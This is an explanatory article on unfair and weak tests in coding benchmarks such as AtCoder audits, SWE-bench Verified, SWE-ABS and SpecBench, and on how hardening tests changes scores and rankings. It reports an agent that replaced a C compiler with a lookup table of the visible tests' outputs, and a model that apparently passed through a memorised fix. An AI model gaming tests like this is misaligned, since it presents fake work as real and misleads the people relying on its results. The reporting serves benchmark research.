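The 589 confirmed bugs amount to 2.9% of the audited programs and cover 74 of the problems. In 545 cases the program gave a wrong answer, and in 44 it crashed. Some failing inputs were tiny. One program had to find the length of the longest piece of text that repeats without overlapping, and for the text "aa" it answered 0 instead of 1.

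#### When eight solutions are wrong

The largest correction in the table removed 125 programs that had been counted as broken by Codex's tests, based on the eight solutions. Of these, 123 attempted the same problem. The researchers ran 80 accepted programs on the disputed inputs, and most gave the same outputs as the programs counted as broken. For the problem with 123 cases, they also checked all 200 sampled programs, which confirmed the correction. If the eight solutions made errors independently, they should almost never be wrong together like this.

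This correction favours the program being tested. If most of the accepted programs shared a bug, the vote would treat their wrong output as correct, so the audit could miss a common misunderstanding that AtCoder's own tests had also missed.

The researchers also found that three reference solutions would have kept all 589 confirmed bugs, while one would have kept 92.5%. But they compared only bugs that had already survived every check, which leaves out any false accusations that fewer reference solutions might have let through. The result therefore doesn't show that three are enough for a fair test.

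As a further check, a model reviewed the 589 findings using newly written solutions, without seeing the expected outputs. On one problem, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the buggy programs, and two brute-force approaches revealed the error. After the researchers settled such disputes, none of the expected outputs had to change.

#### When the input is illegal

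A language model wrote each validator from the problem statement alone, before it could know which inputs would break a program. Knowing this could have led it to interpret the rules too loosely. Before use, each validator had to accept all of AtCoder's own test inputs and reject an empty input.

Those entry requirements are weak, so the researchers also tried to get invalid inputs past the validators. A model from a different family produced 354 malformed inputs, and the validators rejected them all. They also rejected all 62 inputs that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a list with duplicates where none were allowed. Even if those 62 were a random sample of possible violations, zero mistakes would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

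All 589 of Codex's findings rested on legal inputs, but the other agents also used illegal ones. Applying the same checks to all five agents removed 1,094 accepted programs because every input that had broken them was illegal. That left 906 confirmed bugs across the five agents, including 317 that Codex had not found. Without validators, the total would have more than doubled, and most of the reported bugs would have had no valid evidence.

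Very few illegal inputs caused this damage. The researchers checked the agents' inputs for 103 of the problems and found that 0.08% to 3.79% were illegal, depending on the agent. A single illegal input can break dozens of correct programs, so even when few tests are illegal, a very large share of the programs judged wrong can be correct.

The figure of 906 is a minimum for the sample, because the researchers did not look for new legal inputs to break the 1,094 dropped programs, and some of those programs may well be wrong. One researcher reviewed 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none. From the randomly chosen part of that review, the researchers estimate that at most 1.87% of the findings are false.

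#### Official tests were still stronger

The agents found bugs that AtCoder had missed, but replacing AtCoder's tests with any one agent's would have been a mistake. On a separate set of 26,682 wrong programs, most of the agents' tests did nearly as well as the official ones:

| Tests | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| AtCoder's official tests | 93.6% |
| The five agents, separately | 91.9% to 93.2% |
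| Random inputs, up to 50 per problem | 82.7% |

These figures count logic errors and crashes but not slow programs. AtCoder had rejected every program in the set, and its tests score below 100% here mainly because they had rejected some programs only for running too slowly. The official tests caught 1,136 programs that Codex's missed. That number can't be compared directly with Codex's 589, which came from a different group of programs, but it shows that the two sets of tests miss different programs and work best together.

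Contest problems are unusually easy to audit because they come with exact input limits and hundreds of accepted solutions. The researchers had also left out problems with more than one right answer. Ordinary software projects tend to have a single official solution and a loosely written request, so the third kind of unfair test is common there.

### Tests that demand one implementation

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI model gets a bug report and the project's code, and hidden tests check the model's fix. Those tests come from the developers' own fix, so they may check details that aren't in the report.

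In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they raised. The audit found that 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them, had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular implementation details | 35.5% |
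| Wide tests, which check behaviour missing from the task description | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

OpenAI says in its summary that all 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions, but in its more detailed account it attributes some of the flaws to the task descriptions. The narrow and wide tests alone make up 54.3%.

These percentages describe only the audited tasks, not the whole benchmark. The auditors picked tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so flawed tasks are probably overrepresented in this sample. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that estimating the overall rate would take a representative sample. The 82 flawed tasks do show that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

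The `is_century` problem also occurred in a real project, with a narrow test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report asked for type information to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The developers' fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests imported it by name. A model could fix the diagrams perfectly and still fail, because the bug report didn't give the function's name.

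One example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The developers had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task described only one of these problems, but the tests covered all three.

Unfair tests can also reward memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this option around version 4.1. A model working only from the description would fail these tests, but one that had memorised the real fix could pass, so the tests favour the kind of overfitting that hardening is supposed to prevent.

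OpenAI recommended replacing it with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), an automated check had flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human reviewers had flagged 34.1%. Another project collected 119 tasks that people had reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

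Attackers that see a reference solution can add to the problem by writing tests that require its incidental choices as well as correct behavior. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system designed to avoid this, but its developers still had to revise or remove over-specific new tests in 53 of 500 tasks.

### Drop, loosen or amend

When a seemingly correct program fails a test, somebody has to decide what to do with the test. Counting votes is not enough. Liang and colleagues recommend going back to the written specification, with help from brute force, input rules or an independent reviewer. For the leap-year function, the decisions might look like this:

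| Disputed test | What the specification requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "2100 is false" | A century year must be divisible by 400 | Keep it |
| "0 is true" | Nothing, because year 0 is out of range | Drop it |
| Import `is_century`, then check 2100 | The right answer, but no helper | Loosen it to check only the answer |
| Year 0 must cause an error | Nothing, but users may need it | Ask the owner, and amend the specification if the answer is yes |

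**Dropping** a test makes sense when nothing in it is worth saving. It takes little effort, but it can remove a lot of useful material along with the faults. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a benchmark that leaves out whole tasks if their tests are weak or depend on one implementation. That filter and another that removed easy tasks cut 1,144 tasks to 619.

**Loosening** suits a test that checks a real requirement in too specific a way. The pylint test could generate a diagram and look for the type information, whatever the functions behind it are called. A test that is loosened too far may no longer catch wrong programs, so before accepting the new version, a tester should run it on the wrong program that the original was meant to catch and make sure that program still fails.

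**Amending the specification** makes sense when a requirement matters but nobody wrote it down. Other software has to call Django's `edit_only` option by its exact name, so loosening the test would defeat its purpose, and the task description should give the name instead. The sympy task's owner could either drop the tests for the two unmentioned problems or add those problems to the description.

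Whoever is responsible for the software decides whether to amend the specification. An attacker with that power could make any failed attack succeed by inventing a requirement, and a programmer could excuse any bug by removing one.

In this last case, the attack hardens the specification as well as the suite. If two careful programmers give different answers for a legal input, and each can defend theirs from the text, the text is ambiguous. Barr and colleagues describe an older method of working through possible sequences of inputs and deciding what the output should be for each. It tends to uncover many missing and inconsistent requirements, because someone has to commit to an answer in cases nobody had considered.

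Amending a specification changes which programs are correct. Once the specification requires an error for year 0, a program that returns false for that year becomes incorrect. It would be unfair to judge the program by the new rule until its programmer has had a chance to read the rule and respond.

Some amendments also make old tests wrong. Requiring an error for year 0 adds behaviour and leaves every existing test valid. But suppose the owner decides that, for years before 1582, the function should follow the calendar Europe used then, in which every fourth year was a leap year. The right answer changes for 12 century years, from 100 to 1500, and a test that checks that 1500 is not a leap year has to be reversed. Barr and colleagues separate these "changed requirements" from ordinary additions because the new oracle must override the old one instead of extending it.

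The wording of the amendment affects how easily a programmer can overfit to it. A programmer can satisfy "Year 0 must cause an error" with a special case for 0. "Any year outside 1 to 10,000 must cause an error" is a general rule, so −4 and 10,001 are also fair inputs for the attacker to try next.

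## How many wrong programs do hardened suites catch?

The direct way to find out is to grade old programs again with the new tests.

In 2023, EvalPlus hardened HumanEval by enlarging its test suites about 80-fold. Scores fell because some wrong programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. HumanEval's functions take a few values and return one, so it is easy to generate inputs automatically and run a reference solution to get the expected outputs. Large software projects are harder to test this way.

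In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests to the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-benchVerified. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the tests, and the system flagged a task if an agent's patch (its changes to the code) and the developers' official fix behaved differently on them. Two of the researchers then read each flagged case to decide whether the original tests were too weak.

One weak test came from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A curve-fitting function was supposed to handle missing data in its two inputs, but the original test covered only data missing from both at once. One agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when data was missing from just one input.

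Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 92 (15.7%) of the 584 agent patches previously accepted for those tasks. The researchers also found that the software that read the test logs sometimes misread a test's name when the entry ran over two lines, so some results went uncounted. Extra tests could not have fixed this fault. Repairing the software exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two changes exposed 169.

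### How SWE-ABS hardens a suite

*SWE-ABS*, by a team that includes two of the same researchers, describes a more aggressive method meant to catch mistakes that the developers had no reason to anticipate when they wrote tests for their own fix.

The method has two stages, and GPT-5 does most of the writing. The first stage looks for code that the tests don't run:

1. The model reads the bug report, the official fix and the original tests, and writes more tests that cover unusual cases.
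2. It looks through its new tests for anything that depends on how the official fix happens to work, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes those tests more general.
3. Software finds the relevant lines of code by program slicing. It starts from the lines that the official fix changed, then follows values back to the lines that set them and forward to the lines that use them. It stays within the same function or class.
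4. The model writes tests for any relevant lines that no test runs yet.

The second stage looks for mistakes that the tests run but don't notice:

5. The model writes up to two mutants of the official fix. Each is meant to be a plausible wrong patch that passes the original tests.
6. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the reported bug and whether it behaves differently from the official fix. The system drops the irrelevant ones.
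7. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests so far, the model adds a test that the mutant fails and the official fix passes.
8. If a mutant that is equivalent to the official fix fails a test, the model loosens that test.

One of the mutants came from astropy, an astronomy library that reads data files in which "NO" marks a missing value. According to the bug report, the library should accept that marker in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and passed the original tests because they used only the first two spellings. Like the near miss in the leap-year example, it handled the known cases without following the general rule.

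The vote seems reliable, since it agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 sampled mutants. Step 8 has a weakness, however. In one case, the model's supposed bug in matplotlib, a plotting library, was code that differed from the official fix only by a missing comment. An equivalent mutant can reveal that a test is too strict only if its code differs in substance from the official fix, because a copy like this one passes every test that the fix passes.

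### The password that was a number

A task from Django, the website framework, shows the kind of gap the method closes. Django can start a separate program for working with a database. The task was to pass the database password to that program in an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. These settings must be text, so the official fix converts the password to text first, but the original tests only used passwords that were already text.

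Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed. The new tests use a number as the password, and those patches fail.

This is fair only if a number is a legal password. *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the main justification for the new test is the conversion in the official fix. A strict reviewer might want the task description to say that the function must accept numeric passwords.

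### One accepted patch in five

The original tests accepted 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified as of December 31, 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.78%. The AtCoder audit confirmed bugs in only 2.9% of accepted contest programs.

The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. *SWE-ABS* calls a task "strengthened" if the new tests reject at least one patch that the old ones accepted, so one such patch from any of the 30 agents is enough. The average submission's score fell by 14.56 percentage points, or about 73 tasks. The top submission, the coding agent TRAE running on the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

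The team also ran the tests from the earlier project on the same patches:

| Tests | Tasks strengthened | Patches rejected | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 10 | 105 | 0.70 points |
| *SWE-ABS* | 251 | 2,184 | 14.56 points |

The paper describes this as a 25-fold improvement. Its baseline of 10 tasks is lower than the 26 Yu and colleagues reported because the two counts of weak tasks used different submissions. The choice of model may also explain part of the improvement. The comparison lists a cost of $1.60 per task, the same as the earlier project reported for GPT-4o, which suggests that the team reused those tests instead of making new ones with GPT-5.

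The method also worked with the open-weight model GLM-4.7. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-4.7 strengthened 31, the same number as GPT-5. Its tests lowered the average score by 15.93 points, compared with 19.40 for GPT-5's.

### Which steps did the work?

The researchers measured the effect of adding each stage:

| Tests used | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial new tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
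| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests aimed at mutants as well | 251 | 14.56 points |

Simply asking a capable model for thorough tests accounts for about three-quarters of the strengthened tasks. Slicing and coverage add only eight tasks, as one would expect if most missed mistakes are in code the tests already run.

The mutants add 53 tasks according to this table and the team's conference slides, although the paper's text gives 44. The second stage also gives the model more attempts at writing tests, so some of the gain may come from those attempts rather than the mutants. In the small AdverTest experiment, extra attempts accounted for about half of the improvement from further rounds.

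### What was wrong with the patches?

Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Most of the others used the wrong type of data, as in the password example, or mishandled an edge case such as an empty input. The *SWE-ABS* conference slides give a different breakdown, with 46 logic errors, 29 incomplete fixes, 13 type errors and 12 boundary errors, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

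Django's administration pages have a button for saving an edited record as a new one. The button should appear for users who are allowed to add records, but Django was checking whether they could change existing ones. One patch got the logic wrong by requiring both permissions. It passed the original tests because none of them covered a user who could add records but not change them.

One patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed a bug only partly. Programmers can make customised versions of SymPy's permutation objects, but the library's own operations kept turning them back into ordinary ones. The patch corrected the most common way of creating a permutation but missed an internal function that other operations use. The original tests didn't check what those operations returned.

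The rejections are evidence that the official tests were weak, but they don't show why the agents made the mistakes. *SWE-ABS* suggests that agents write such "shallow" solutions because their training rewards them for passing tests, but this experiment can't show whether that is true. The official tests were hidden from the agents, so an agent could not have fitted its patch to them unless it remembered them from training.

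### Rankings among close competitors

All 30 submissions changed rank. TRAE's fell from first to fifth, and one from an agent called Bloop rose from 25th to 14th. The paper summarises the changes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If submission i moves by dᵢ places and there are n submissions, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

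The main results give 0.82, and an appendix gives 0.79. Applying the formula to the published ranks gives

1 − (6 × 752) / (30 × 899) ≈ 0.83,

which is closer to the main figure. The small remaining difference could come from how the team handled tied scores.

The number of rank changes makes the effect look larger than it is. All 30 original scores were between 70.4% and 78.8%, so losing a few tasks could move a submission several places. Even the earlier project's tests, which rejected only 105 patches, changed the rank of 24 submissions.

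A separate comparison covered 29 models that used only a command line. Their original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%. The hardened tests lowered every score, but no model moved more than three places in the ranking. The weak tests had therefore inflated all the scores but still showed which models were much better than others.

### Hard tasks can have weak tests

Results on SWE-bench Pro suggest that a benchmark can have weak tests even when agents do badly on it. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and covers several programming languages, and the best agent in this part of the study had passed only 45.89% of them. The team tried to harden the tests for 150 of the benchmark's tasks and strengthened them for 97. The average score fell by 16.46 points, much like the fall on Verified. A task can be difficult because it requires changes to many files, even if the tests check very little of the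 result.

The *SWE-ABS* slides go further and say that the method strengthens a larger share of tasks in Pro than in Verified, 64.7% compared with 50.2%. Those percentages aren't comparable because the team picked the 150 Pro tasks from those that at least one agent had passed, while Verified's 500 include tasks that no agent had passed. The method can't strengthen a task that has no accepted patches to reject.

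The rate also varied by language. The new tests strengthened 49 of 65 Python tasks but only 2 of 11 in TypeScript. With so few TypeScript tasks, it's hard to tell whether their original tests were better or the method worked less well on them.

### Were the rejected patches really wrong?

*SWE-ABS* counts a patch as wrong if it passes the old tests and fails the new ones, so the count is only as reliable as the new tests. Some of these were unfair despite steps meant to prevent that. The researchers read the results for all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details of the official fix.

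One of these was for pytest, a tool for running tests. Pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The official fix displayed the data safely and happened to shorten it to 42 characters. A generated test then required every patch to keep the displayed data within 42 characters, a limit that wasn't in the bug report.

The team corrected the tests for these 53 tasks by hand, and the main results use the corrected versions. Leaving the tasks out altogether gives a more cautious estimate:

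| How the 53 tasks were handled | Tasks strengthened | Patches rejected | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 206 | 1,683 | 0.86 |
| Corrected by hand | 251 | 2,184 | 0.82 |

The lower count is still 15.2% of the accepted patches, so the main finding holds after the corrections, assuming the researchers caught most of the unfair tests. Their false-rejection figure of 10.6% is the share of tasks that needed correcting, not the share of correct patches that the final tests reject. Measuring that would require a set of patches independently known to be correct.

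*SWEPatchTest* scores agent-written tests on 27,749 patches that the official tests accept and 54,830 that they reject. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the largest share of wrong patches.

| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests have the best result in the first column, but they also reject about half of the correct patches. In one case, the tests required an error message when a setting in Caddy, a web server, was empty. Neither the bug report nor the official tests required this, so a correct patch failed.

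These figures may somewhat understate how good the agents' tests are. A patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests, so an agent's test loses credit if it catches a mistake that the official tests missed. The benchmark's filter for weak tests reduces this problem.

Having the official fix helps considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix in only 59.29% of tasks. SWE-ABS can check its tests against the official fix as it writes them, which removes many false expectations. However, developers can't use this method in ordinary development, where nobody has written the correct fix yet.

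### The opposite error

TRAE's true success rate may differ from its hardened score of 62.2%, because the original tests also reject some correct patches. SWE-ABS re-graded only patches that had passed those tests, so it couldn't raise any score.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* examined failed patches. Two language models compared each task's tests with its description and flagged the tests for 117 of Verified's 500 tasks as too strict. A model then loosened those tests, and the researchers re-graded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, of which 1,331 (61%) passed. If all of them were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45.

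The researchers treat these gains as upper limits, because some of the tests may now be too loose. To measure this, they had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. In four of the five tasks that accounted for most of those passes, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

The possible gain of 45 tasks is more than half the average loss of 73 under SWE-ABS, so the two errors are similar in size. One can't just add the gain to the hardened score, because the studies may have used different submissions and neither figure is exact. Loosening the unfair tests, adding the missing ones, and regrading every patch, including those that originally failed, would give a better estimate.

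### Newer agents

The submissions in the SWE-ABS study date from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a cleaned-up version of SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and even the lowest-scoring of the 11 systems passed 87.2%.

These scores don't show how the newer agents would do on hardened tests. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, but most of the repairs corrected unclear instructions or faults in the grading software. They classified only 34 tasks as having insufficient tests. Their engineers did not write new tests, so they removed 33 of these tasks and added one check to the other.

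One of the removed tasks asked for a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored anything and always reported finding nothing would have passed.

Dan and colleagues found 34 such tasks out of 731, a much smaller share than the 97 out of 150 that SWE-ABS strengthened. They had AI models and engineers review the tests, whereas SWE-ABS ran new tests on real patches and counted any task in which at least one accepted patch failed. Many of the 642 remaining tasks may therefore still have gaps that only a new test would reveal.

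Among the 29 command-line models, the hardened tests rejected 21% to 23% of the accepted patches from the four highest-scoring models and 27% to 30% from the four lowest. This hints that better agents will make fewer hidden mistakes, but the difference was small compared with the gap in the models' scores. The stronger models had also passed many more tasks, including harder ones, so the two groups' rejection rates cover different sets of tasks.

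### Scoring a suite on the mutants that shaped it

Some papers report how well their hardened tests kill mutants but don't re-grade existing programs. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 large changes to 29 software systems. Each task gives the agent a proposal written by the software's community, averaging about 5,000 words. The original tests checked only part of what the proposals required.

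To find the gaps, the researchers altered a requirement in the proposal, for example by changing a default value or removing a feature. A language model then changed the reference solution to match. This produced 1,688 mutants that violated the original proposal but passed the tests of the system's existing behaviour.

| | Original tests | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 1,480 | 2,234 |
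| Mutants killed | 1,031 | 1,620 |
| Mutation score | 61.08% | 95.97% |
| Average line coverage | 60.07% | 78.50% |

The original score of 61% is useful evidence because the project's developers wrote those tests without seeing the mutants. The tests missed more than a third of the deliberate violations.

The rise to 96% is partly circular. Of the 754 added tests, 622 were written to kill surviving mutants, and Peng and colleagues kept each of these only if it killed its target. They then scored the suite on the same mutants. The score shows that the model could write a suitable test for 589 of the 657 survivors, or about 90%, but it doesn't measure how well the new suite catches mistakes its tests weren't written to catch.

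A fairer measurement would set aside some mutants before writing the tests and use only those for the final score. Even then, the same process would have produced both groups of mutants, so both might lack the same kinds of bugs. SWE-ABS avoids this problem in its main result by using mutants to write the tests but scoring the tests on patches from 30 independent submissions.

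## Does showing a coding agent harder tests make its code more general?

After hardening, the leap-year suite has seven tests: the four known cases, plus "2200 is false", "2400 is true" and "2028 is true". The suite now rejects both the lookup table and the near miss. But if whoever wrote the table can read the new tests, they can pass them by adding three rows. The seven-row table gets four leap years right instead of two, but it is still wrong about 2,421 years.

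The near miss fails only the test "2200 is false". Its programmer could add a second exception for 2200 beside the one for 1900, or ask why 1900 and 2200 differ from 2000 and 2400, which leads to the 400-year rule. The same seven tests can therefore lead to code that is almost as narrow as before or fully general.

Held-out tests can show which happens more often. Let V be the share of visible tests that the finished program passes, and H the share of held-out tests it passes. Even the seven-row table has a V of 100%, so only a higher H would be evidence that the code had become more general.

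### Early evidence from program repair

Automated repair tools wrote code to satisfy visible tests long before language models did. GenProg, for example, edits a buggy program by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program, and stops when every test passes. The tests are its only specification of what the program should do.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar repair tool on 998 buggy programs that students had written for six short C assignments. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other with software so that it ran every branch of a correct solution. The tools used the instructor's tests to make repairs, and the researchers used the generated tests to evaluate them. The median repair passed every test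 the tool had used but only 75% of the held-out ones.

The researchers also gave the tools a quarter, half or three-quarters of the instructor's tests. Repairs made with more tests generalized better, passing more of the held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear, but individual repairs varied widely around it. Each assignment had only six to nine instructor tests, so a quarter of them meant two or three tests.

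A later study of four repair tools, *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021), found almost none of this benefit. Between 13.8% and 41.6% of repairs passed an entire independent suite, depending on the tool. Larger visible suites led to better repairs and suites with higher coverage to worse ones, but both effects were extremely small.

Other researchers tried adding generated tests. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) altered the inputs of existing tests and looked for repairs that crashed or misused memory. These checks need no expected answers, but they can't catch a leap-year program that returns true for 2100. Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches*, generated tests that exposed 39 of 79 probably overfitted repairs. A person had to supply the right answers. They also showed that a repair tool could use the new tests to avoid overfitted repairs, and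 might then find correct ones.

In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) gave generated tests directly to a repair tool. Nobody supplied the correct outputs, so the generator ran the buggy program and recorded its outputs as the expected ones, which meant that some tests required the buggy behaviour. To limit the effect of those tests, the system dropped any generated test that left the tool unable to find a repair.

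The repair tool found repairs for 42 of 224 real Java bugs, and the extra tests had very different effects on two kinds of mistake:

| Problem with the original repair | Repairs affected | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| It broke something that had worked | 19 | 16 improved, 2 got worse |
| It fixed only part of the bug | 13 | 2 improved, 2 got worse |

The buggy program is a good oracle only for inputs it already handles correctly, so the generated tests could protect working behaviour but could not show what a complete fix should do. Of the repairs the researchers checked by hand, only one went from wrong to fully correct. The figure of 16 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers evaluated the repairs with tests from the same generator, including the ones the tool had used.

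Generated tests labeled with human help seem to make repairs more general. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019) describes a system that asks a person whether particular outputs are wrong and uses the replies to label its generated tests. Repairs made with 30 such tests failed 10.3% of held-out tests, compared with 14.9% for repairs made with a hand-written suite.

### Visible parts, hidden combinations

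A coding agent also reads a description of the task, so it can learn more from a failing test than a tool that only rearranges code. SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures how well agents' code generalises when they build large programs from scratch. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines.

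1. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, most of which check one feature each.
2. It writes code, runs the visible tests and revises, while a separate search program decides which version to develop further.
3. Held-out tests check whether the same features work together in the final version.

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference solution passes both the visible and the held-out tests.

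The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

G = V − H

Agents nearly always reached a V close to 100%, but H varied greatly. Weaker models had larger gaps between V and H, almost entirely because they passed fewer held-out tests. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

The worst gaps were on the largest tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

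Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways in which features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 features form 4,950. But tasks over 25,000 lines had only 54 visible tests on average, compared with 53 for tasks under 10,000 lines, so there was about nine times as much code per test. The trend may therefore be due as much to having fewer tests per line of code as to longer programs.

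#### The compiler that could not compile

In the C compiler task, the agent had to write a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the programs in the visible tests through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and produced code that printed the stored output.

| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
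|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |

Codex had already written 7,900 lines of a real compiler, but the search program selected the table instead because it compared versions only by their scores on the visible tests.

Most failures were unintentional. One SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table, so queries that combined grouping with a join failed.

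### What happened when the visible tests got harder

An obvious remedy for the SQL failure is to show the agent some tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues compared three sets of visible tests: the original set, the original set plus some combinations, and a fuller set with combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. They used the same held-out suite in each case.

Adding combinations reduced the gap for the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed, no matter how many tests the agent could see.

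These figures need some care, because the gap depends on two scores:

change in G = change in V − change in H

Zhao and colleagues report that the gap between the SQL agent's visible and held-out scores shrank by 26 points, but they don't give the scores themselves. If the visible score stayed the same, the held-out score rose by 26 points. But the new visible tests were harder, and if they lowered the visible score by 26 points without changing the held-out score, the code became no more general. The improvement could therefore be smaller than it looks. The SQL task also has only 11 held-out tests, so 26 points is about three tests.

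The compiler result is harder to dismiss. With the original tests, V was usually close to its maximum of 100%. If that was true for this agent, most of the 25-point increase must have come from a fall in H, so the harder tests left it with a worse compiler.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the SQL agent could already make features work together but had no incentive to do so until the tests required it. The agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once in the compiler, where many parts depend on one another and a fix for one failure can easily cause another. This explanation fits both results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

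### Gaming or inability?

SpecBench calls G the "reward hacking gap", meaning that a positive gap shows an agent chasing the test score instead of doing the task. This describes the lookup-table compiler well, but it is doubtful for the SQL database. The agent that wrote the database may have tried to build a working system and failed, and Zhao and colleagues themselves say that the failure was not deliberate.

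The gap between visible and held-out test scores doesn't show whether an agent gamed the visible tests or was unable to solve the held-out ones, because the held-out tests are harder by design. Even an agent that had never seen the visible tests would probably do better on single features than on combinations of them. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, as some broken compilers in the experiment did.

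A growing gap between scores on visible and held-out tests does not prove that seeing the visible tests made an agent's code worse. A comparison with agents that were not shown those tests would help show whether it did. To take invented numbers, suppose that agents not shown the single-feature tests pass 70% of them and 40% of the held-out tests, which combine features. Agents that see the single-feature tests while they work pass 100% and 60%. Seeing the tests widens the gap from 30 points to 40, but it also raises the held-out score by 20 points, so the code is more general.

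A C compiler built under human supervision shows another way a gap can arise. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line compiler using a different visible suite, more than 900 test programs for the GCC compiler. The compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the single-feature tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests.

Nearly all of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. The GCC collection tested whether valid programs ran correctly, not whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. Hundreds more tests of valid programs would not have exposed this weakness, just as a hundred tests of ordinary years would not expose the near miss.

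The score of 83.3% also makes the compiler look more general than it was. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the GCC collection, so they weren't new to the compiler. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed about 66% of the other 149.

### Revising code to pass generated tests

Developers don't have a finished test suite for a bug they have just discovered, so an agent may write a test from the bug report and revise its fix until the test passes. Ahmed and colleagues studied this approach on 449 bugs in Python projects.

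In one experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet retried the 220 bugs for which its first fix had failed the generated test. It was given the test and information about the failure, and could revise the code or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more fixes that passed, but 14 of them failed the project's real tests. Adding these 22 to the fixes that had passed without revision raised the share that failed the real tests from 21.8% to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

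Fourteen failures out of 22 is a poor result, but the model had already failed once on these bugs, so they were probably harder than average. The revisions helped a little overall. Of the eight correct fixes, seven had been wrong before. The revisions also broke two other fixes that had been correct, so the net gain was five.

The researchers tried hiding the generated test to make it harder to overfit:

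| What the model saw after a failure | Claude: passed generated test | Claude: also correct | GPT-4o: passed generated test | GPT-4o: also correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and details of the failure | 22 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Details of the failure only | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Only that the test had failed | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

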